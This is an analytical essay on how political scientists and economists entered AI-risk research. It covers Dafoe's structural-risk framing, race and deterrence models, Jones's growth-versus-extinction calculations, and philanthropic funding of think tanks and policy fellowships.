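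States may be prepared to run larger risks than companies. In a handbook chapter written in 2022, Dafoe compared an AI race to an all-pay auction, in which the losers must pay their bids too. The textbook version has two bidders, each with a private value v for the prize that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The best strategy is to bid v²/2, so the average bid is 1/6, a third of the average value of 1/2. Dafoe used the bid to represent risk, so a leader who thought that winning the race mattered as much as avoiding nuclear war would be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

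In the model, rational rivals stop well short of certain disaster, which is mildly reassuring. Dafoe gave several reasons why a real race could be worse. Leaders would be playing this game for the first time, and some would put their pride or their regime's survival above the material stakes. If each side believed its own systems were safer than its rival's, each would overestimate the other's recklessness and take more risks in response. The model also leaves out the many people a nuclear war would kill in countries that had never joined the race, because bidders in an auction pay only their own bids.

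### Did the article draw political scientists in?

The dates mostly count against the idea that the structural framing brought political scientists into the field. According to GovAI, Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016, and the Oxford programme followed in 2017, becoming the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, records that Dafoe's programme grew into the institute's largest team. The programme left the university in 2021 to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucracy.

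The idea that a race could make AI more dangerous predates Dafoe's programme. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race at the Oxford institute in 2013, in "Racing to the Precipice", and found that a winner-takes-all contest can push developers to choose speed over caution. Bostrom, the institute's founder, is a philosopher, so political scientists did not introduce this idea to the field.

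Much of the article's substance was also in the research agenda that Dafoe drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018. The agenda covers threats to the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the balance between attack and defence, and races that come at the expense of safety. It describes four possible catastrophes: entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI that does not share human values, and a slow loss of everything that competition does not reward. Dafoe treated all four as externalities, the economists' term for harms to people other than those who cause them.

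The agenda also called for expertise in domestic politics, international relations and national security. Dafoe thanked Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, among others. All three were established scholars of international relations who had given their time to the subject before the call in Lawfare for social scientists to join the field.

GovAI grew after the article appeared, according to its annual reports. In 2019 the centre had 7 core researchers and 16 affiliates, and its first fellowship attracted more than 250 applications for 5 places. Trager and the political scientists Joslyn Barnhart and Sarah Kreps visited, and Michael Horowitz gave a talk on autonomous weapons and deterrence. In 2020, GovAI reported 9 researchers and 21 affiliates, and Barnhart and Trager had become senior visitors. The centre and CNAS also held a workshop on AI and international stability.

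Personal acquaintance with Dafoe explains why the senior visitors came better than the article does. Trager had commented on the agenda by 2018, and he and Barnhart co-wrote "The Suffragist Peace" with Dafoe, a 2020 study, unrelated to AI, of how votes for women affected war. The article's influence would be easier to see among the fellowship applicants, most of whom Dafoe did not already know. But a summer in Oxford working on AI would have appealed to many of them anyway, and GovAI listed the article as only one of four opinion pieces it published that year.

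Other security scholars came to the field independently. Davis (2019), a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, drew on a report about AI and strategic stability that his centre and a partner organisation published on 13 February 2019, two days after the Lawfare article, so its contributors can't have been responding to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn had examined AI and the risk of nuclear war for RAND in 2018. These people came to AI from nuclear strategy, where new technology that might threaten a second strike was already a standard topic. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024), a review of structural risk, found that research on it remained limited. One of the exceptions it named was strategic weapons and deterrence, which scholars were already studying without the new framing.

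The article probably did more to give people, including those from other disciplines, a shared vocabulary. Dafoe told the University of Oxford that his programme combined political scientists with philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers. Its teaching included a syllabus on AI in China and the supervision of doctoral students. His 2022 chapter takes the term "structural risk" from the Lawfare article, and a course on AI governance was still using the chapter in autumn 2025. GovAI's alumni now work in governments, at leading AI companies and at think tanks such as CSET and RAND. Zwetsloot went to CSET and later founded the Horizon Institute, which places technical experts in government. The framing seems to have taught some political science to people outside the discipline, which is different from bringing the discipline into the field.

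### Cooperation between machines

Some of the ideas later entered computer science. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe compared controlling AI with the much older problem of political order. Societies have long had to control armies and corporations that are more powerful or better informed than the people they serve, and they sometimes fail, as in military coups and the Enron fraud. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. Dafoe noted that almost everyone working on the control of AI was an AI researcher, and argued that experts in governance could help.

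The most concrete result was research on "cooperative AI". In 2020 Dafoe and seven co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which proposed that the field work directly on machines that can cooperate and help people to cooperate. Their examples ranged from drivers sharing a road to states negotiating arms control. They helped to organise a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where the speakers included James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford.

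Fearon's best-known article explains why states fight when a peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. One reason is that each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other reveals. Another is that neither can commit to keeping a promise once the balance of power has shifted. AI systems that negotiate with each other could face both problems, but unlike a government, a program might be able to prove what it will do by showing its code. GovAI credits this research with leading to a $15 million philanthropic foundation.

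Here the structural framing gave political scientists and machine-learning researchers a specific task to work on together, somewhat as red-teaming gave virologists one. Its influence also depended on one person, Dafoe, who wrote the agenda, co-organised the workshop and later joined DeepMind.

### Deterrence between AI powers

By 2025 people outside political science were using its ideas to plan for a contest between states over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. That March, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published "Superintelligence Strategy". They argued that rivals would sabotage any state close to dominance through AI, beginning with covert cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured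 AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought states could use it to deter each other from racing recklessly. Defence scholars at RAND, including Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons.

The security dilemma helps to show what is wrong with trying to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable when both sides have a secure second strike, because neither gains by going first. Sabotage works only before the rival has succeeded, so a state that is unsure how close its rival is has a reason to strike early. The European powers were in a similar position in 1914. A state that expects sabotage will also hide or harden its data centres, which its rivals may read as a sign that it is about to pull ahead.

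Dafoe's chapter gives further reasons for doubt, though he wrote it before this proposal. Once a country could reliably retaliate, more nuclear weapons added little, and China kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades. Each improvement in AI may continue to bring an advantage, so states may never reach a comparable point at which they can relax. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test but find it much harder to tell what a data centre is being used for. Inspectors could help, but the access they need to confirm that a state is complying may also reveal its vulnerabilities to rivals.

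Defenders of the 2025 proposal can reply that the danger it describes already exists and that governments should manage it openly. States do sabotage each other's weapons programmes, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges showed. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* observes that Washington and Beijing each recognise the risks of advanced AI but fear that restraint would help the other. If so, neither will slow down without a way to check on the other, whatever it thinks of deterrence.

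The word "race" can itself add to the pressure. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military spending on AI was then far too small to count as an arms race. Dafoe agreed in 2022 that most of the rivalry concerned supply chains, industry and prestige, and that weapons were a minor part. But he had no doubt that the great powers saw leadership in AI as critical to their future wealth and power, and governments act on what they believe about their rivals.

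### Predictions, owners and states

The structural framing has produced few testable predictions. Dafoe cited the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber's crash as cases in which commercial races led to excessive risk, but he also cited a study by Will Hunt that judged aviation's safety institutions favourably. The framing can accommodate both, because competition undermines safety only when institutions are weak. To turn that into a prediction, a researcher would have to measure the strength of the institutions before knowing the outcome. For example, a researcher could check whether AI companies shorten their safety testing when a rival's model overtakes theirs, and whether the effect is smaller in countries with stricter regulators.

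Kilian proposes instead to map scenarios and simulate how technology and society affect each other. Simulations can reveal unnoticed consequences, but they can't show whether their assumptions are true. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of attack and defence is closer to being testable, since researchers could in principle measure how many flaws attackers and defenders each find as AI improves.

It is also unclear who should carry out the remedies. A company can assign an accident to its engineers and a misuse case to its security team, but no office is responsible for the pressure on five competing companies. If all five were in one country, a regulator could impose the $2 billion fine. If two were abroad, the fine would make only three careful, and the yearly risk would still be 5.4%. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), in the foreign-policy journal *Orbis*, traces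 peacetime attempts to control the spread of a technology back to 1945. The first, the American Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology, failed in negotiations with the Soviet Union. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that the right institutions could radically reduce the risks from AI and might even eliminate them. By 2022 he was calling international bodies with real power "far from our current geopolitical realities".

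Most of this work centres on states, particularly the United States and China, because it came from political science. That discipline has excellent tools for analysing two rival governments, but less to offer on a single company whose models governments depend on, or on countries that will be affected by AI without building any. The 2018 agenda also covered inequality, public opinion and domestic repression, so the structural framing does not require this narrower focus.

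GovAI has since changed its priorities. It now describes the "central focus" of its research as the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, which would include a war between great powers. International coordination remains one of its main research questions, and it still supports work on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable corporate decisions. But a political scientist who joins GovAI today enters an institution that puts the subject that security specialists brought to the field ahead of slower harms that have no attacker.

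## Structural framing and economics

Economists were studying two of those slower harms, job losses and monopoly, long before anyone called them structural risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed both in their 2019 article and credited other researchers with the mechanisms. AI might favour big companies if its returns grow with scale, and it might put people out of work if it makes machines a more attractive substitute for labour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that economists were already paying attention to AI, so the structural framing can't have drawn them in. It gave some of their existing work a new label, and it wasn't what led the few economists who later studied extinction risk to that subject.

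### Automation, growth and monopoly before 2019

Much of this work treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A company automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. That pushes workers out of the task but also lowers costs and raises demand for the tasks that still need people, so wages may rise or fall. Joseph Zeira published the original model in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a research programme on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, lists papers by the pair from every year between 2017 and 2023. In their best-known study, one more industrial robot per thousand American workers cut the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

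Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what would happen if machines took over research as well as production. They found that growth could become explosive if machines did everything, but that any tasks still needing people might limit growth.

In 2017, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz looked at who would get the gains from AI. In an invented example, a call centre employs 100 people at $10,000 a year each, and its owner replaces them with software that costs $400,000, saving $600,000. If the workers all find other jobs at $8,000, they lose $200,000 between them. The owner could compensate them in full and still be $400,000 better off, but is not obliged to. If the owner lives abroad, the workers' government may be unable to tax the gain. Korinek and Stiglitz ended by speculating that superhumanly intelligent machines might push human living standards down towards subsistence.

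Economists disagreed about monopoly. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, doubted that data gave big companies a self-reinforcing advantage, because each extra batch of data improves predictions less than the one before. He had an obvious conflict of interest, but his statistical point is sound.

All of these economists presented their work as labour, growth or competition economics, and none of them presented it as research on AI risk.

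### Jones on growth and extinction

According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, Charles Jones began studying catastrophic risk from AI after noticing that its developers described it as potentially more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Out of curiosity, he did a rough calculation. He knew the literature on existential risk, and his first paper on the subject cites Bostrom, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and a report for Open Philanthropy, but not the Lawfare article.

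In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, running it for T years multiplies each person's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The growth and the danger arrive at once, survivors keep the higher consumption for ever, and a single planner maximises everyone's expected wellbeing, counting death as zero.

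One more year of AI raises consumption by g and brings a chance δ of losing everything. The planner should therefore continue until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The size of the population and the weight given to the future cancel out, because they scale both sides equally. Jones put the value of a year of American life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6.

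If g is 10%, five times the usual American rate, and δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and running the AI is worthwhile until people are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption is e^4, or about 55, times today's level. This takes 40 years at 10% growth, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. Then v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and v reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's level. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

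Jones acknowledged that he made up the values of δ, and the result depends heavily on them. If the yearly risk δ is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, below the threshold of 6, and the planner should never switch the AI on, whether γ is 1 or 2.

Jones pointed out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. With γ at 2 and the yearly risk at 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, accepting an 11% risk of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average already has a v of 13 and would want to shut it down at once. Everyone shares the same risk of extinction, so somebody has to choose for both of them, and Jones's model assumes a planner who does.

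His second version compares a one-off gamble with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The acceptable risk is 7.1% because unlimited wealth adds little to wellbeing in this model. With γ at 2, wellbeing has a ceiling of 7, and the average American is already at 6. If the alternative were to stay at 6 for ever, an immediate jump to the ceiling would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

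The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. If AI also halved the death rate, people would live 200 years on average instead of 100, and the planner should accept a risk of nearly 30%. In this case, giving more weight to the distant future makes the planner accept more risk. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because the birth rate stays fixed while deaths fall, so the population grows faster. In Jones's variant with a fixed number of births a year, a planner who did not discount the future would still accept a risk of up to 50% to double life expectancy. Many readers will take such results as a reason to doubt how the planner adds up lives.

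Jones noted that his model did not consider that spending on safety might lower the risk, or that it might be best to wait until the risk had fallen. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a 2024 extension of his model for effective altruists, added the option of a pause, and a correction from August 2025 found that some pause is best in certain cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, half of which could be removed by spending. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which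 cuts the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the optimal amount would be zero.

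Jones raised the structural problem only in his closing paragraph, where he wrote that what AI labs do has "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asked whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research, but did not answer. The five competing developers face the same problem, and a tax would work like the fine in that example. Setting the tax at the right level would require an estimate of δ.

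### Korinek and the economics of transformative AI

Korinek had started connecting the two subjects by 2020, when he and Philip Trammell surveyed how growth theory handles "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They published the survey through the Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on how to do the most good in the long run.

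*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges". Some, such as growth, innovation and income distribution, are conventional topics for economists, but decision-making power and safety risks had mostly belonged to other disciplines. The same three people edited *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a book of sixteen studies for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The studies cover job displacement and the concentration of power, among other subjects. In their introduction, they say economists should hurry because leading AI laboratories and researchers expect systems to match or exceed human abilities in nearly every field, possibly within a decade.

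All three also helped edit the second volume of the Digitalist Papers, a collection of 21 essays on the same theme published in December 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). A small circle therefore organised much of this field, just as one had earlier produced the three framings. AI companies have begun to fund related work, including OpenAI, which offered grants for workforce research in 2026.

Economists now contribute to official reports on AI risk too. Acemoglu was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which made labour-market impacts one of two topics under "systemic risks". Korinek and the labour economist David Autor reviewed drafts informally. Acemoglu and Autor had studied automation for years, and the report's categories had widened to include it. Still, only a minority of economists take an interest in extinction risk. In *AI and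 Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones introduced catastrophic risk as "a topic that we talk less about".

### Jobs and output in 2026

Call centres are a good place to look for jobs lost to AI, since chatbots do much the same work. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from a year earlier.

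Revelio says only that the decline "coincided with" the rise of chatbots, but its comparison with other office work is stronger evidence of a link. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed the same trend as other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while the others kept growing. Of the call-centre workers who moved to new jobs, half took other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and about one in nine moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software.

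However, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article from November, reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, a centre of the industry, employs about 1.9 million people and is still growing. That figure covers much more than call centres, so both reports can be right. AI may even move some work to poorer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier.

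In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with how it would look without the rush to build data centres. He estimated that data-centre investment alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%. That investment has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to American GDP. Including the accompanying stock-market boom, the gain is about 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower.

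These effects come from spending on AI, and they would be much the same if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman left productivity out of the calculation and described the signs of improvement in it as "debatable and not large". He also warned that this was a single model. By his figures, Americans spend about 2.5% of GDP a year on data centres and their equipment, so the 1% of GDP that Jones thought justified in most cases would be two fifths of that.

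Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions at the Federal Reserve Board in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers, and judged that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. They finished most of the analysis by June 2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and expected large and lasting effects later.

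### How large the effects will be

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth differ by more than a factor of seven. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that companies would profitably hand to AI (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on each (about 14%) to get roughly 0.7% over the decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

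This calculation covers tasks that AI makes cheaper and largely leaves out AI that speeds up research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti include research and still expect growth to accelerate slowly, because of what they call weak links. If a project takes ten hours and a machine does nine of them instantly, a worker can finish at most ten times as many projects. Automating 99% of the work raises the limit to a hundred times. The largest gains therefore come when machines take over the last few tasks.

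In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Both results depend on what they call a "heroic measurement", for which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks people had automated in each year.

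*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these weak links. They disagree mainly about whether AI will leave important tasks that only people can do, and for how long. Past automation is a poor guide if AI can do research itself. Carollo and colleagues cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as one sign that AI is speeding up research. That makes the computer-industry case look less far-fetched. But a mathematician can check a proof on a computer, whereas a new drug must still be tested in people, so quick progress in mathematics may reach the wider economy slowly.

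The risks from AI could be large even if its effect on growth stays modest. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, took Jones's latest essay as grounds for expecting modest growth effects for a decade or two. Yet Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links which slow the benefits may speed up the risks. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make the economy far richer, but a criminal using an AI that is superhuman at programming could do great damage by breaking one link, such as the financial system. A small effect on GDP in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe.

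### Control, politics and things without a price

In Jones's models, catastrophe means that everybody dies. Only consumption and years of life count towards wellbeing, so a future in which people live long and comfortably under the rule of machines, or of the few who own them, is worth as much as a free one. Yet researchers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state, worry about something close to that future.

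Growth models also usually leave out politics. Economists have theories of lobbying and political power, but these are hard to combine with everything else in the models. To compensate people who lose their jobs, a government has to tax the people who gain, who will have more money to lobby against the tax. Many governments also rely heavily on taxing wages, so their revenue could fall just as more people needed help. According to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue for preserving governments' capacity to pay for a response. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has made workers better off mainly when workers had the power to insist on it.

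Economists can estimate the value of safety from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, but the survival of the species has no market price to put into a model. Jones's planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of dying is the same. Jones noted that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify more caution than his figures imply.

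The same difficulty arises with jobs. Revelio cites the International Labour Organization's finding that, in poorer countries, the jobs most exposed to automation are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people get into steady work. Wage data include the pay cut of someone who leaves a call centre, but not the school-leaver whom no call centre ever hires.

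## Whether the framings or the funding brought the experts in

Most of the economists who took up AI risk already had university or central-bank posts, so they could change topic without changing employer. Many of the security specialists took new jobs, and Open Philanthropy funded a good number of those. The organization made AI a priority in 2016 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The case that funding brought the experts in rests largely on Open Philanthropy's grants.

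### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET, the think tank that later published the briefs on AI accidents and biological risk. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the grant as large compared with its previous ones. Open Philanthropy later gave CSET more money, then made grants to a group of technology fellows and to RAND.

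| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million | General support, over three years |
| January 2022 | First 15 technology policy fellows | $2.87 million | Salaries, hosts, running costs |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
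| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school, China centre |

CSET received about $102 million in under three years. The gifts to RAND began the year after Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, took over there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates the first to April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the largest AI gift in the table. Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million for biosecurity and $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which brings RAND's total to at least $41 million. Matheny could spend all of it at his discretion.

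Open Philanthropy gave CNAS, the think tank that published Danzig's report, $4.8 million over three years for work on AI policy. A separate Open Philanthropy grant of about $101,000 paid for American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to keep military AI from starting a conflict by miscalculation.

Remco Zwetsloot, co-author of the 2019 Lawfare article, saw the effects of such funding when he helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that hiring technical people with no policy experience was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Those policy people got the job before they learned the subject, which is what we would expect if funding brought the experts in.

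Zwetsloot then ran the fellowship, which was meant to open policy work to technical people, and went on to direct the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that grew out of it. Open Philanthropy's list of the first 15 fellows and their hosts has ten at think tanks and other non-profits and five in government offices. Each fellowship cost about $190,000. In July 2026 Binghamton University told students that Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni (*Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026).

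When the funder took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it wrote that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) says that in the early years the funder mainly supported training programmes and young research centres, and that a shortage of talent had held the funder back.

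The grants supplied posts to apply for, but they do not seem to have drawn people in with high pay. Most Horizon fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, which Zwetsloot said was nowhere near what they could make in the private sector. Somebody who accepts a pay cut to work on AI policy probably cared about it already. Funding of this kind can determine how many people enter a field, and from which professions, without being the reason any of them wanted to enter it.

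### The argument behind the 2019 grant

If a framing persuaded the funder, it could have recruited people through the funding. For CSET there is written evidence of this. The funder based its case on *Technology Roulette*, Danzig's 2018 report, which it had paid to publicise. It agreed with Danzig that national-security policymakers often focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to reduce accidents or emergent effects. It put "some of the most important potential risks" from advanced AI in those two categories, and gave arms races and pressure to strike first as examples of emergent effects. Deliberate misuse appears only in a clause of the background section.

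In 2016 Karnofsky expected to give less attention to risks that were neither accidents nor misuse. By January 2019, half the argument for one of his organisation's largest grants rested on something close to structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not publish the term until February, so it cannot have influenced the grant, but Danzig's version of the idea could have.

CSET's first staff included William Hannas, who had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch; Jamie Baker, who had spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces; and Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. A centre worried about accidents might have hired safety engineers, or sociologists who study disasters. CSET probably chose people with national-security backgrounds because it was supposed to advise national-security officials,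 who are more inclined to listen to former colleagues. Accidents and emergent effects influenced what the funder worried about much more than which profession it hired.

The published reasons for the grant may also be incomplete. The official who investigated the grant did not write the page, and CSET's staff reviewed it before publication. The page's case for the grant also relies heavily on Matheny, whom it describes as combining concern about new technology with government experience to a unique degree. The funder said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He moved to the White House in March 2021, but CSET received its $38.92 million five months later, which suggests that the funder valued more than his leadership.

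At least one part of the accident argument reached CSET's research. Helen Toner advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI at Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, before she became CSET's director of strategy. In 2021 she co-wrote CSET's brief on AI accidents. She brought Open Philanthropy's way of thinking with her, so framing and funding are very hard to separate in her case.

The funder's emphasis has since shifted toward misuse. In a call for AI governance proposals that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving used malicious people deliberately misusing AI as its example of how catastrophic harm could happen. An applicant in 2026 had more reason to write about misuse than CSET's founders had in 2019.

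### The Politico investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main allies on the subject had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on the committee that had recently proposed licences for AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. In the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) explained that this was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits cover the pay of people who work in government.

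Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write AI laws. Two other critics were more troubled by the ideas: Deborah Raji, who later re-examined the 2016 accident problems with Dobbe, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They feared that a well-funded network was drawing Washington's attention to speculative long-term dangers and away from harms AI was already causing.

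The funder replied that it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start, that fellows and their hosts chose what to work on, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a source close to Horizon who said some fellows were sceptical of the donor's views. The article also counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

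These replies mostly address the suspicion that a donor was telling fellows what to say. A donor can also influence the work by choosing the subject. The 2022 programme offered places in AI or biosecurity policy, so a specialist in housing or tax had no reason to apply. Within those limits the fellows' work was fairly varied. One of the first went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, and Zwetsloot mentioned others who examined AI tools for fairness or studied technology infrastructure in Africa. This work is close to what Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Washington to discuss.

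Politico's findings are better evidence of influence than of recruitment, because they show where the fellows worked but little about how they became interested. Open Philanthropy gives the backgrounds of the first class. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, for example, was already studying for a doctorate in health security and had worked on health policy at the National Academies, so her fellowship moved her from one part of health policy to another. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. But Horizon selects people who want such careers, and Founders Pledge was presenting Horizon to possible donors.

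Government documents released in 2026 raise the same difficulty in Ben Buchanan's case. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny used the 1970 law to bring Buchanan from CSET into the Biden White House, where he helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China. Moskovitz, CSET's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, which later supported the limits. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that fellows hired this way might be serving their organisations' funders. Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior White House staff.

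Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month. The Examiner itself observed that donors often choose people who already agree with them. The grants probably made Buchanan more influential and may have helped him reach the White House, but he was interested in AI before CSET existed.

### The backlash of 2026 and the companies' money

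In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted a much cruder version of the funding explanation. Its target was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many of AI safety's donors and recruits. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that organisations linked to the movement were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the president called fears of AI a hoax. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort by Trump allies to make Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the face of this "doomerism". Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*,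 reported that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that warn about AI.

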